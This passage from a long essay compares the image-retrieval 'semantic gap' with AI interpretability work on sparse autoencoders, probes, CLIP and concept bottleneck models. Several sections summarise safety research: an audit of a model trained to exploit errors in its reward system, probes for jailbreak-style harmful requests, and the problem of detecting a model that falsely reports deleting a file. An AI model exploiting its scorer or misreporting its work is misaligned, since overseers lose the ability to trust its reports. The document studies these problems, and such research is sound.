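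*Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reached a similar conclusion on a safety task. The team trained probes to recognise harmful requests and tested them on unfamiliar ones, including attempts to trick the model into answering. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect. A probe using a single SAE latent couldn't fit the training data well. One using about 20 latents could, but it was clearly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar requests.

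The team suspected that its sparse autoencoders had been trained on too little conversation, since their training data was general text. Further training on chats closed about half the gap, but the team still decided to give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The result came from one task, which favoured ordinary probes because the researchers had labelled examples of exactly what they wanted to detect. However, people had hoped sparse autoencoders would help with this kind of practical task.

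### Which score should improve?

Researchers had usually shown that a new sparse autoencoder was better by plotting its reconstruction error against the number of active latents. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 200 sparse autoencoders on eight measures, including how well they separated related concepts and how often absorption occurred. Improvements on the usual plot did not reliably bring improvements on the other measures.

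Matryoshka sparse autoencoders were less accurate at reconstruction but much better at separating concepts, and their advantage grew with the size of the dictionary. This is good evidence that improved training can help, and that researchers who looked only at reconstruction could have rejected the better design. It doesn't show that these autoencoders would beat an ordinary probe.

Image annotation had a smaller version of the same problem. Yavlinsky and colleagues had to choose how far each training photograph's influence should spread through feature space. A wide spread was better for ranking photographs for a given keyword, and a narrow one for choosing keywords for a given photograph. Using a different setting for each task was reasonable, but it meant that neither score showed which setting was best in general.

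### Latents from an untrained network

Researchers often score latents by having one language model describe what a latent responds to, then testing whether a model can use the description to predict the latent's response to new text. A high score should mean the latent is easy to interpret. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this test on language models whose weights they replaced with random numbers. In many settings, the scores and reconstruction quality were similar to those for trained models.

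A random network has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on the text, which has plenty of structure. A latent that responds only to the word "river" is very easy to describe, whether or not the network has learned anything about rivers. The researchers found that latents from trained networks were often more abstract, while those from random networks tended to respond to particular words. The average score didn't reflect this difference, so the result is stronger evidence against the score than against every latent in a trained network.

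Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead, for example by fixing the latents' directions at random values. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. When a probe used a few of the latents, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72 respectively. On artificial data with known units, autoencoders explained 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 9 percent of the units.

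The artificial data may be unlike a real network, so the 9 percent is not an estimate for language models. But the random versions are a serious problem for anyone relying on the standard scores, because if training the directions adds only 0.03, the remaining 0.87 can't be evidence that those directions are the network's own.

### Finding concepts nobody asked for

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) defended sparse autoencoders in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. They accepted many of the negative results but pointed out that these mostly came from tasks where the researcher had named the concept beforehand. They argued that sparse autoencoders are more useful for suggesting concepts that nobody has thought of.

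The distinction is sound, but discovery methods should also be compared with baselines, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) makes such a comparison. Its method finds latents that predict an outcome, such as which headlines people click on, and uses a language model to turn them into hypotheses. On real datasets, it produced about twice as many statistically significant findings as other recent methods, with far less compute. The latents came from numerical summaries of texts, so the findings were about headlines and readers, not about how a language model works.

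In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded, using sparse autoencoders among other methods. The fourth team could only talk to the model and failed. Since the successful teams could also search the training data, their success doesn't show how much the autoencoders contributed.

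Google DeepMind has continued to release sparse autoencoders while raising the standard for using them. In December 2025, it released Gemma Scope 2, a large collection for its Gemma 3 models that uses Matryoshka training. That same month, members of its interpretability team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which recommends choosing a task with a measurable result and using a more complicated method only if the simplest one falls short.

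## Did the available concepts match what people wanted to know?

Benchmarks test systems on questions researchers choose. Peter Enser and Christine Sandom, at the University of Brighton, instead collected questions that people had asked archives. For one study, they gathered 1,270 requests to eleven film archives, most of them commercial.

*Search Behavior of Media Professionals at an Audiovisual Archive* (Huurnink, Hollink and colleagues, 2010) describes how Sandom and Enser sorted the requests. They set aside the roughly 10 percent that asked for a known item, such as a film with a certain title or star. They checked the rest for specific content (a particular person, place or event), generic content (a kind of thing) and abstract content (an idea). They found specific content in 68 percent of requests, generic content in 56 percent and abstract content in 2 percent. One request can contain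 several kinds, and these percentages imply that at least 24 percent contained both specific and generic content.

One client wanted footage of Stirling Moss winning the Kentish 100 Trophy at Brands Hatch on 30 August 1968. A racing car detector would shorten that search, but it couldn't distinguish this race from any other. Sandom and Enser (2003), in *Archival moving imagery in the digital environment*, concluded that such details have to be documented in words. Roughly 71 percent of all requests needed this kind of information, if we include requests for known items, which also depend on a title or a name.

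### Other archives, other requests

Enser found a similar figure in an earlier study of still pictures, which Collins (1998) reports in *Providing Subject Access to Images*. The study analysed 2,722 requests that staff at the Hulton Deutsch Collection in England had recorded on a standard form. In 69 percent of the requests, the customer wanted a unique subject, such as the paddle steamer Medway Queen rather than paddle steamers in general. Customers specified a time in 34 percent.

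Collins's own results were different. Collins studied 187 queries to two historical photograph collections in North Carolina, which users wrote down during a visit or made by letter, fax or telephone. Generic terms, such as "fire brigades" or "snowman", appeared in 57 percent of the queries, and specific terms in 42 percent. But Collins put most times and places in separate categories, while Sandom and Enser counted a named place or time as unique, so the gap between 42 and 68 percent overstates how much the two groups of users differed.

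Collins's visitors mentioned a visual property, such as colour or an interior view, in only 7 percent of their queries, although one version of the form asked for visual details. Eight queries had subjective requirements, including "small town feel" and "images old people can relate to". Collins doubted that any index could have covered these, and thought people would have to look through the pictures themselves.

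How well the concepts match people's searches also depends on the archive's customers. Huurnink and colleagues report that frequent search terms at a commercial image library included "woman", "beach" and "computer", which are well suited to concept detectors. Trademark lawyers may want the logos most similar to a given one. In *Towards a Comprehensive Survey of the Semantic Gap in Visual Image Retrieval*, Enser and Sandom (2003) accepted that content-based methods could be powerful for this task, because a logo has no background or context to interpret. The 68 percent therefore applies to film archives and shouldn't be generalized to all image searches.

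Written descriptions did not always match people's requests either. Enser, Sandom and colleagues (2006), in *The Reality of the Semantic Gap in Image Retrieval*, collected 492 requests from 17 collections, along with 1,058 images and their catalogue entries. Of the images that staff had supplied for requests about a subject, 18 percent had none of the request's words in their entries, or had no subject description at all. Another 29 percent matched only after someone changed the search terms. Picture librarians had been using their own knowledge to connect these requests to images.

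### A fridge, a first and a coronation

Hare and colleagues discuss three kinds of request that show where the pixels run out.

The simplest request was for a photo of a 1950s fridge. The matching photo was titled "Roomy Fridge", and its catalogue entry gave a date of about 1952 and the model as an English Electric 76A. A detector could find the fridge and, with enough examples, might learn what fridges of that decade usually looked like. But a modern retro fridge has the same look, and a real 1952 fridge could be photographed in somebody's kitchen forty years later. Only a record of when the fridge was made or when the photo was taken can establish the date.

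Other people wanted the first or last occurrence of something. *Automatic Annotation of Images from the Practitioner Perspective* (Enser, Sandom and Lewis, 2005) gives real examples, including the first microscope, Prince Charles's first public engagement, and Roger Bannister breaking the tape at the end of the first mile run in under four minutes. Detectors might find a runner and a tape, and face recognition might identify Bannister. But whether his run was the first depends on earlier races, which the photograph doesn't show. If historians discovered an earlier mile run in under four minutes, the same photograph would no longer answer the request.

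The hardest request was for George V's coronation "but not procession or any royals". Detecting a procession is feasible, but royalty is a status rather than an appearance, so a system would need a list of the royal family in 1911 and a way to recognise each face. Any royal it missed would leave an unwanted picture in the results. Suppose there are 200 photographs of the coronation, and 150 of them show the procession or a royal. If the system rejects 90 percent of those 150 and keeps the other 50, it returns 65 pictures, 15 of which (23 percent) show what the client asked to exclude.

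The exclusions also remove most of the visible evidence that a picture is related to a coronation. The remaining pictures might show a decorated street or a crowd waiting behind a barrier. Without a caption, a detector could hardly connect them with George V's coronation rather than some other public celebration.

Enser and colleagues argued that better image analysis wouldn't remove the need for text, because somebody must first have written down who or what a picture shows. A person doesn't have to label every picture, though, because once one photograph is labelled as Bannister, a program can look for the same face in others.

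### What did observable concepts gain?

By leaving out subjective concepts, Snoek and Worring avoided many disagreements over labels. Two people watching a shot will usually agree on whether it contains a windmill, so one person's labels can train a detector and another's can test it. They would agree much less often on whether the shot is romantic. Without this restriction, it would have been hard to build hundreds of detectors by one method or to compare them in a shared benchmark.

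Observable concepts were also useful to people whose requests contained names. The Netherlands Institute for Sound and Vision, a large broadcast archive, had catalogue entries for whole programmes, but its customers mostly wanted pieces of them. Huurnink and colleagues analysed almost six months of the archive's logs and found that 66 percent of 27,246 orders were for part of a broadcast. Customers who picked out their own fragment took a median of nine and a half minutes to place an order, compared with under four minutes for a whole broadcast. Among search terms that matched the archive's thesaurus, 70 percent were proper names. (Only about a third of the queries they matched against it contained such a term.)

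One customer searched for "saab airplane shots" and bought 13 seconds of a 35-minute documentary. A catalogue search can find a documentary that mentions the aircraft, and an aeroplane detector can then find the 13 seconds. Huurnink, Snoek and colleagues (2010), in *Today's and Tomorrow's Retrieval Practice in the Audiovisual Archive*, tested this kind of combination on queries based on the archive's logs. Adding speech transcripts, low-level features and concept detectors to the catalogue significantly improved searches for both shots and whole programmes. The detectors helped about as much as each of the other two methods.

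Some of those queries were also guesses. An archive employee looked at what customers had searched for and bought, then wrote the queries they might have used if visual search had existed. Still, the results suggest that the requests in Enser and Sandom's studies were a poor reason to reject detectors altogether, though a good reason not to use them alone.

### What do people ask about a model?

People want interpretability for several purposes. A developer debugging a model wants to know what causes a certain kind of mistake. An auditor may want to know whether a model has an objective its developers didn't intend, and a scientist may hope to learn something nobody knew before. Anyone running a powerful model would like a warning before it does something dangerous.

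Observable concepts are most useful for debugging. A developer who suspects that a network recognises boats by the water can name both concepts and collect pictures of each. An auditor often needs to confirm that a concept is absent, which is closer to the coronation request. If a bank wants assurance that its lending model doesn't use applicants' ethnicity, a probe that misses one form of the concept gives false reassurance, much as a royal whom nobody recognises ends up in the client's results. This comparison is an inference from the archive studies, which didn't involve neural networks.

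The nearest equivalent to those studies is *Questioning the AI* (2020), in which Liao, Gruen and Miller interviewed 20 designers of AI products and developed a list of questions that users might ask. For example, users might ask what data a system learned from, how often it is wrong, or what would have to change for it to give a different answer. Many of the questions, including these, aren't about a model's internal concepts.

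For *"Help Me Help the AI"* (2023), Sunnie Kim, Watkins and colleagues interviewed 20 users of Merlin, an app that identifies birds. They cared more about practical help than about technical details. They hoped explanations would show them when to trust the app, how to take better photographs and how to identify birds themselves. They preferred explanations that pointed to parts of the bird, which is encouraging for concept bottleneck models trained on wing colours and beak shapes. But users may prefer an explanation that wouldn't make them better at these tasks.

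### Do concept explanations help?

In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) gave 240 people a debugging task: working out which attributes of artificial animals mattered to a network's predictions. The researchers generated the pictures themselves, so they could control the attributes and measure how much the network relied on each one. Participants who saw a range of pictures with the network's predictions did better than those who saw concept-based explanations.

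This result is disappointing for concept explanations, though it came from one method and one set of artificial animals. The problem is familiar from image annotation, where a method looked useful until someone compared it with a simple baseline.

Doctors have tested explanations on a more realistic task. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that names the features dermatologists look for in a mole and marks where they appear. In a study with 116 clinicians, the explanations increased their confidence in their diagnoses and their trust in the system, but didn't make the diagnoses significantly more accurate than the same kind of support without explanations. This result is mixed, because extra trust is useful only when the system's answers are correct.

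In a follow-up by Chanda and colleagues, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images each. Explanations raised their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles) by 2.8 percentage points over AI support alone, which is less than half an image in 16. This small gain could still matter across thousands of patients if it holds up outside a reader study.

Dermatology should also be a favourable case because it has an established vocabulary of visible signs, its users know that vocabulary, and a biopsy can show who was right. People auditing a language model usually have no such vocabulary and no comparable test.

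### Deception is not an observable thing

A photograph of one man handing money to another may show a purchase, a loan or a bribe. Whether a statement is deceptive also depends on context. If a language model writes "I have deleted the file" and the file is still there, the model may be lying, mistaken or writing dialogue for a story.

To call the sentence a lie, we need to show that it is false, that the model represents it as false, and that the model is trying to make someone believe it. Anyone can check whether the sentence is false by looking for the file, and a probe for truth may help show whether the model represents it as false. There is no comparably direct test for whether the model is trying to make someone believe it, which is the condition that separates lying from fiction.

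Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argued in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have the examples they need to evaluate such a detector, because they can't confidently label enough responses as deceptive or honest. They considered several ways around the problem and judged them useful but insufficient alone. The shortage of labeled examples limits what we can conclude from the high scores of some deception probes. If a researcher instructs a model to lie, the label is fairly secure, but the probe may be detecting obedience to that instruction.

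Researchers could follow Snoek and Worring and label only what they can check. For example, they could count a statement as deceptive only if it is false and the model answers the same question correctly in other conversations. This would make the labels much more reliable, but it would leave out misleading statements that are literally true, which a careful deceiver might prefer.

The comparison with photographs is too pessimistic in one respect. A photograph of a bribe shows nothing of the men's intentions beyond what the camera recorded. If a model has something like an intention to deceive, that intention must affect the computation that produces the answer. An activation could therefore contain evidence of it that is missing from the answer, although it is hard to know when we have found that evidence.

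### Concepts that people don't have

A model can also have useful concepts that people lack. The best evidence comes from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that was given only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract some of its concepts and teach them to grandmasters.

They began with positions in which AlphaZero had considered several lines of play and preferred one. They then searched for a direction v in activation space along which the preferred line scored higher than the rejected ones:

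v · activation on the preferred line > v · activation on a rejected line

This resembles a concept activation vector, except that the positive and negative examples come from AlphaZero's choices, so nobody has to name the concept or collect examples of it.

Many such directions would be useless to a person, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. They trained another version of the network on positions that illustrated a concept and kept the concept only if this training helped the network choose AlphaZero's moves in new positions. They also checked for novelty by comparing how well activations from human games and from AlphaZero's games could account for each direction. A direction was more likely to represent something new if the activations from human games accounted for it less well.

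Four top grandmasters then took part in an experiment. They first tried to find the best moves in a set of positions, then saw the moves AlphaZero preferred, and finally tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions. Nobody had given them a name or verbal definition for any of the concepts, so they had to learn from examples. This was rather like relevance feedback with the roles reversed, since the machine marked the examples and the person worked out what they had in common.

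However, only four grandmasters took part, and no comparison group studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from practice or from a better sense of AlphaZero's general style. The novelty test is also limited because it compares AlphaZero with the moves people have played, and a grandmaster may understand an idea without having had the chance to use it.

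Even so, this is stronger evidence than a plausible name for a latent, because it tests whether people can do something new with the concept. Chess makes such a test unusually easy, because a strong program can be used to check which move is better and the students were among the best players in the world. With a concept from a language model, there may be no best answer to check against, and it is unclear which experts should take the test.

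### New words for a model's concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) proposed a more general solution, which is to create new words. They argued that people and machines divide up the world differently, so people need new words for the machine concepts they want to learn and the human concepts they want to teach machines. A good new word would be general enough to use in many situations but precise enough to be informative.

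Their method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only that word's vector. The training examples show the behaviour the word should produce. In their demonstrations, one new word controlled the length of the model's answers and another made its answers more varied.

People already understand length and variety, though, so the demonstrations show that people can use a new word to teach a machine a human concept, which is easier than using one to teach people a machine concept. A new word also doesn't explain a machine concept by itself. Researchers can already refer to every latent in a sparse autoencoder by its unique number, but they can't learn what the latent does from that number. A long description in ordinary English might also often be good enough.

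Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues addressed the problem of definition in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) by asking the model what each new word meant. After learning a word from examples of incorrect answers, a model described it as meaning answers that lacked completeness, coherence or meaning. The researchers tested such definitions by putting them into prompts in place of the new words and measuring whether the model still behaved the same way.

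This is a better test than asking whether a definition sounds right, but it tests the definition on the model rather than on people. Some definitions contained what the researchers called machine-only synonyms, words that affected the model much as the new word did but seemed unrelated to a human reader. A definition made of such words could pass the test perfectly and still give a person the wrong idea of the new word's meaning in the model.

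## What narrowed the gap in the end, and can interpretability use the same solution?

Image search improved most when researchers stopped choosing which features of a picture to measure and let a neural network learn them. By 2014, neural networks were much better than other methods at sorting photographs into 1,000 ImageNet categories, which came from WordNet. Several groups then tried such networks on retrieval. In *Deep learning for content-based image retrieval*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2014) named the semantic gap as the main obstacle and called their first results encouraging.

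### Reusing a classifier

In *Neural Codes for Image Retrieval* (2014), Babenko, Slesarev and colleagues ran each photograph through a network trained on ImageNet. They recorded the 4,096 activations of one of its later layers, rather than its predicted labels, and ranked photographs by the distance between these vectors. Searching by colour histogram works the same way, except that it compares histograms instead of activations.

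They tested the network on finding other photographs of the same building, scene or object. On 1,491 holiday photographs, its mean average precision was 0.749, close to the 0.774 of the best earlier method in their comparison. Turning sideways photographs upright had added about 0.03 to its score. On photographs of Oxford buildings, it scored 0.435, against 0.676 for the best earlier method. These scores were remarkable mainly because nobody had trained the network for this task.

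The network's final layer gives a score for each of the 1,000 categories, so it is in effect a set of 1,000 concept detectors. It did considerably worse than the unnamed numbers two layers earlier. Two churches may get nearly the same category scores even when an earlier layer preserves the differences between them.

Babenko and colleagues then trained the network further on 213,678 photographs of 672 landmarks. The score for Oxford rose to 0.545 and the score for holiday photographs to 0.793. But on photographs of small indoor objects, the average number of correct results among the top four fell from 3.43 to 3.29. When they trained the network on household objects instead, that number rose to 3.56 and the Oxford score fell to 0.393. Like colour histograms, the learned vectors were better for some purposes than for others.

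*CNN Features off-the-shelf* (2014) also used an ImageNet network, but compared parts of pictures at several sizes and added standard processing. This raised its Oxford score from 0.322 to 0.680, still well below the previous best of 0.817. On Paris buildings it reached 0.795, slightly above the previous best of 0.782.

Its results for named concepts were more one-sided. A linear classifier on the activations recognised 64 attributes, such as "has head" and "is furry", with a score of 0.915, compared with 0.737 for the best earlier method and 0.5 for guessing. On indoor scenes, the activations gave an accuracy of 69 percent, compared with 38 percent for Object Bank, which describes a picture by the responses of many object detectors. So the activations, whose individual numbers had no names, described a room much better than a list of named detectors did. Interpretability researchers would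 now call the linear classifier in these experiments a probe.

### The same thing or the same kind of thing?

Barz and Denzler (2020) report in *Content-based Image Retrieval and the Semantic Gap in the Deep Learning Era* that, for a few years, the best hand-designed methods could still compete with activations from networks trained for other tasks. Learned representations clearly outperformed hand-designed methods once researchers trained networks for retrieval itself, for example by requiring two photographs of the same landmark to lie closer together than photographs of different landmarks.

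Barz and Denzler tested whether this progress extended to searches for meaning. They ran several of the milestone methods on Oxford buildings and on 25,000 Flickr photographs labelled with 25 concepts, including "lake", "sunset" and "portrait". They used the 3,054 photographs with only one label as queries and counted a result as relevant if it shared that label. Scores on the buildings rose steadily from one method to the next, while scores on the concepts fell slightly. Telling one Oxford college from another depends on fine visual detail, which helps little in recognising portraits in general.

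Barz and Denzler concluded that the semantic gap had grown, but their evidence shows only that methods designed for one task became slightly worse at another. Still, researchers who looked only at the building benchmarks could easily have thought they were closing the gap. Barz and Denzler blamed this partly on the lack of an agreed benchmark for semantic search, where what counts as relevant depends on the user.

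### Learning from captions

A network that learns from captions doesn't need a fixed list of categories. In 1999, Mori and colleagues tried to improve content-based retrieval by training a model to predict the nouns and adjectives in text that accompanied images. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) cites that work as a forerunner of CLIP, OpenAI's model for comparing images with text. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with its accompanying text.

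CLIP has one network for images and another for text. Both produce vectors of the same length, so the program can measure how similar a picture is to a sentence. Radford and colleagues first tried to predict the exact words of each caption, but this was slow because people can describe the same picture in many ways. They switched to the easier task of working out which caption in a batch belongs to which image.

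Suppose a batch contains a photograph of a dog, a photograph of a boat, and their captions. Early in training, the similarities might be:

| | "A dog on a lawn" | "A boat at sea" |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of the dog | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Photograph of the boat | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The model turns the similarities s into probabilities:

P(caption j | image i) = exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ÷ sum of exp(sᵢₖ/τ) over every caption k

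The constant τ, called the temperature, controls how much small differences count. With τ = 0.1, the model matches the dog photograph to its own caption with probability 0.88 and the boat photograph to its own with probability 0.73. The model makes the same calculation down the columns, choosing an image for each caption, which gives 0.73 for the dog caption and 0.88 for the boat caption. The loss is the average of −log P over these four correct choices, which is 0.22 here, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Training changes both networks to reduce the loss, which makes matching pairs more similar and the others less similar. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so the model compared each image with 32,767 wrong captions.

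Anyone can then search by typing a phrase, because CLIP turns the phrase into a vector and ranks the pictures by similarity. The user doesn't have to choose entries from a concept lexicon, the step where the students in Huurnink and colleagues' study lost most of the achievable precision. CLIP could also classify pictures by comparing them with the names of categories. It matched the accuracy of a well-known ImageNet network without using any of the 1.28 million labelled photographs that network had learned from. An earlier attempt to classify ImageNet pictures without those labelled photographs had reached 11.5 percent accuracy.

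### "But not procession or any royals"

The training task also determines what CLIP doesn't have to learn. To match the dog and boat photographs with their captions, it only has to detect "dog" and "boat". It would have to process the "not" in "a dog that is not on a lawn" only if the same batch contained a similar photograph of a dog on a lawn, which rarely happens. People also seldom mention in captions what a picture lacks. *Know "No" Better* (2025) found that captions with negation were rare in CLIP's training data and often didn't match their pictures.

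Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, gave CLIP multiple-choice questions with four captions. On one set of photographs, CLIP chose correctly 82 percent of the time when the right caption described what the picture contained, but only 3 percent of the time when it described what the picture lacked. Guessing would score 25 percent. CLIP did worse than guessing because a wrong caption such as "this image does not include a dog" mentions a dog that is in the picture, while the right caption mentions something that isn't. Versions of CLIP with up to seven times as many weights did no better.

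*Know-Thy-Not* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical reason for the difficulty. In a simple example, each photograph has two numbers, one for how strongly it shows a car and one for a traffic light. A street with only a car is (0.8, 0), and a street with both is (0.8, 0.5). If the query "a car but no traffic light" has the vector (1, w), the two streets score 0.8 and 0.8 + 0.5w, so the first ranks higher only if w is negative. But training pulls a caption's vector towards those of the photographs it describes. Photographs that fit this query have a zero for traffic lights, so training pulls w towards zero, and at best the two streets score the same.

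The proof assumes that concepts are independent directions and that no photograph contains a negative amount of any concept. It describes what training encourages, not what a vector can express, so a search program could still make w negative itself, much as Rocchio's formula subtracts irrelevant examples from a query. Kim and colleagues instead measured how well each photograph matched "traffic light" and subtracted a penalty. They tested this on collections where every photograph contained the wanted object and some also contained the unwanted one. Mean average precision rose from 0.63 to 0.83 for one version of CLIP. This method is close to using a concept detector for traffic lights, but it doesn't require training one specially.

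CLIP also has difficulty with relations, such as who is doing what to whom, because it tends to treat a caption as a collection of words. In *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) compared several retrained versions of CLIP. One was trained on contrasting captions, such as a child kissing an old person and an old person kissing a child. Its top result satisfied all of a negated query 53 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for the original CLIP and 44 percent for a version trained on 12 million examples, mostly of negation. On simpler queries, however, it was only one point ahead of the original, so the contrasting captions hadn't solved the problem.

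Abstract ideas are harder to test, since people disagree about which pictures show them. In *Concept Retrieval*, Nizan, Shrout and Tal (2025) start from a picture, such as an astronaut in space, and look for others that share one of its ideas, such as a journey of exploration. They found no established measures for this task, so they devised their own. Those measures rely on the same kind of vectors as the search, so their human evaluation is more convincing. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) uses icons for 1,355 abstract words and has to separate out the icons that spell the word, because a model could read "NEWS" without recognising any other sign of news. *ACVA-Bench* (2026) tested how six image generators illustrate 150 abstract concepts. The generators often produced a stock image with superficial variations and blurred the differences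 between closely related ideas.

Newer multimodal language models process a picture and a question together, so they don't have to reduce each to a single vector before comparing them. Sammani and colleagues relied on such models to judge their search results by answering simple questions, such as whether a cashier is visible. They inferred that the models could do this from their success on harder visual tasks, and did not test it separately. *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) tests current multimodal models on pictures that contradict common expectations, as a boat in a cornfield would, and finds that they still have difficulty. The old "boat" detector that had learned to recognise water would fail in the same way, though today's models fail on far fewer pictures.

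### The gap moves inside the network

Learned representations made retrieval far better without explaining why a picture matched a query. *What Is the Best Practice for CNNs Applied to Visual Instance Retrieval?* (2016) described the reasons for the success of reused networks as "still largely unclear and unexplored". An engineer could say what each number in a colour histogram counted. A retrieval program that uses CLIP can find pictures of snow, but nobody can tell from the vector alone which numbers stand for snow, or whether they also stand for winter, mountains and skiing.

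Image retrieval researchers have therefore begun to borrow from interpretability. Sammani and colleagues based their study of negation on concept activation vectors. They had a language model negate 4,000 captions, then trained a linear classifier to distinguish the negated captions from the originals by their activations inside CLIP's text network. The classifier was right at least 99 percent of the time, even though negation had little effect on CLIP's search results. It may have detected only words such as "no" and "without". Shifting the activations in the direction the classifier had found raised the share of simple searches with a correct top result from 45 to 54 percent.

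In *But Are These Images Conceptually Similar?*, Roberts, Velioglu and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to compare photographs of clothes. A person looked through 100 latents, kept 59 that seemed relevant, and could then choose which ones to count. Long-sleeved clothes had an average similarity of 0.49 to short-sleeved ones, which rose to 0.59 when the comparison ignored the sleeve latents and fell to 0.09 when it used only those. Rui and colleagues had reweighted colour and texture in much the same way in the 1990s, but their users couldn't select sleeves as a feature. The sparse autoencoder method was less successful with necklines, where ignoring the relevant latents changed the similarity only from 0.63 to 0.64.

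### Concepts supplied by a machine

A learned mapping between pictures and words works well for search, and interpretability researchers can use one too. Many have done so with concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts and then use those to predict the answer. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 papers on these models and finds that recent ones increasingly rely on CLIP and language models instead of human labels.

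In a typical version, a language model lists concepts that might help identify each category, such as "black wings" for a crow. CLIP then measures how similar every training picture is to every phrase, and these similarities replace human labels. The review separates choosing the concepts from detecting them, as Huurnink and colleagues did for video. A machine can now do both, which saves a lot of work but means no person has checked either step.

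In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) checked the detection step by giving all the models the same human-written list of concepts and comparing the results with human labels. The table compares a standard model, trained on human labels, with a "label-free" model, trained on CLIP's similarities. The answer score combines precision and recall, the concept score measures agreement with human labels, and 1 is perfect for both.

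| Pictures | Answer, human labels | Concepts, human labels | Answer, CLIP | Concepts, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-drawn shapes | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| Celebrities' faces | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.41 |
| Birds | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.25 |

The answers are about equally good, but CLIP's concepts are much worse. A model can therefore correctly classify a face as a man's while its explanation includes a necktie that isn't there. The species-level labels may account for some of the disagreement on the birds, but they can't explain the result for the shapes, whose properties are known exactly because a computer drew them. Debole and colleagues suspected that CLIP had trouble because the drawings were unlike the photographs it was trained on.

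Machine labels were sometimes good. Grounding DINO, a model that locates objects from a description, matched the bird labels with a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.90. A bottleneck model trained using it had a concept score of 0.79. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) uses a small number of human annotations to refine the machine's concepts. This seems sensible, since even a few human labels can show whether the machine's labels are good or poor.

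Debole and colleagues also noted that published versions of these models get higher accuracy with larger vocabularies, sometimes up to ten thousand phrases. They suggested that a larger vocabulary lets more information through even if the phrases mean nothing, which would make accuracy a poor guide to whether the explanations are true.

Absence is a particular problem. Knab and colleagues point out that a zero for "outdoors" can mean that the scene is indoors, that there is little evidence either way, or that nobody knows. Models that get their concepts from CLIP may also inherit its difficulty with negation. In the experiment on faces, "no beard" was one of the concepts that CLIP-based models confused most with others, as the results on negation would lead us to expect, but so was "smiling", which isn't a negated concept.

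### Automatic descriptions of latents

Sparse autoencoders produce too many latents for people to name by hand, so researchers have automated this work too. One method, Discover-then-Name, uses CLIP to find a word for each latent of an image model. Debole and colleagues mention the drawback that nobody can specify the vocabulary in advance. CLIP's weaknesses suggest another, since it might well give the name "cars" to a latent that responded to streets without cars.

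For language models, the usual method is the one Heap and colleagues tried on random networks: a second model describes each unit, then uses the description to predict the unit's activations. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced an influential version in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). GPT-4 described each of about 307,000 units in GPT-2 XL, an older model, from the passages that activated it most. Each description's score was based on how well GPT-4's word-by-word predictions correlated with the unit's real activations. Just over 1,000 descriptions, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8.

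Even high-scoring descriptions can be wrong. Suppose a latent is active on 1,000 passages in a large collection. The 300 that activate it most strongly are about rivers, and the other 700 are about banks and loans. The describing model sees 20 of the strongest examples and writes "rivers". A test that mixes 20 more of the strongest examples with 20 random passages will probably give this description a perfect score, although it misses 70 percent of the passages that activate the latent. Sampling weaker activations would expose the mistake.

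*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested the OpenAI descriptions more strictly. It checked whether a unit was active on all and only the texts that its description picked out, and whether changing the unit's activation affected the model's behaviour as the description implied. Even the highest-scoring descriptions had many errors, and the units had little or no causal effect of the kind described. Today's stronger models would write better descriptions than GPT-4 did, but if single units don't correspond to anything simple, no short description will be accurate.

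### Asking a model about another model's activations

CLIP learned to connect pictures with language from paired examples, and a language model can learn to connect activations with language in a similar way. In *LatentQA* (2024), Pan, Chen and Steinhardt trained one model, the decoder, to answer questions about the activations of another, the target. They gave the target an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and recorded its activations. The decoder received the activations without the instruction and learned to answer questions about how the target would behave. They knew the right answers because they had written the instructions.

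A user can then ask anything without choosing a concept, collecting examples or training a probe. CLIP has the same advantage over a concept lexicon. The new difficulty is that the second model's answers can also draw on what it learned in its own training. Suppose the first model is given a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, and the second model describes the resulting activations as being about Paris. The activations may contain "Paris", or they may contain only "Eiffel Tower" and the second model added the city.

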